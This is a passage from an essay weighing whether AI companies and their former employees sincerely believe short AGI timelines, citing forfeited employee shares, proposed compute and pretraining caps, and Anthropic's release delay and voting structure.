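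### Employees who gave up money

Individuals have sometimes risked a larger share of what they had than any of the companies has. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected to lose his vested shares. The New York Times reported that they were worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. OpenAI dropped the policy after a public outcry, so he kept the shares.

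Neither publicity nor the value of OpenAI's shares explains a choice like this well, so it is about as good as evidence of sincerity gets. But it didn't make his forecasts any more accurate. In 2024 he gave an even chance of AGI by 2027, and his published estimates have since moved later and then earlier again.

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. People who resign from a technology company usually keep their vested shares and lose the rest, so he probably gave up a lot, but the amount isn't public. According to Randall, he wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade ends, which implies that they expect extremely capable systems by 2030. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, agreed that he and his colleagues think AI could kill everyone, but his estimate covered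 the next ten years.

If the developers were lying about their dates and privately expected AGI much later, an angry former employee would be the ideal person to reveal it. But Coxon described his colleagues as more alarmed than the public. People who leave to warn the world are likely to be the most worried, so they may overstate how common their view is. Still, if the companies had knowingly made up the dates, somebody who had left would probably have said so by now.

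### Actions that publicity couldn't explain

Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) in early September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. With verification, outsiders could also confirm that a company had given something up, which would answer the charge that such changes are publicity.

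Larsen and Dean's cap is the clearest example. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check. In their illustration, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its computing to 19%. Much of the freed computing goes to serving customers, so its revenue might rise for a while. But the company would fall behind any rival that didn't do the same, and if it did this alone for a year, good press would make up for very little of that loss.

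By contrast, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree not to exceed common limits on pretraining until they can understand and monitor AI better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would be good but prefer other proposals. As evidence of belief, Pachocki's proposal has the same weakness as Anthropic's in June, because OpenAI gives up nothing unless its rivals join in.

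The financial circumstances also matter. Anthropic announced its delay soon after a record share sale, when it had plenty of cash. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should ask whether the company would keep the power to pause a release after missing a revenue target. The founders could probably keep that power, since a company they control has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Holding back a finished model for a year while sales were falling would be very hard to call marketing.
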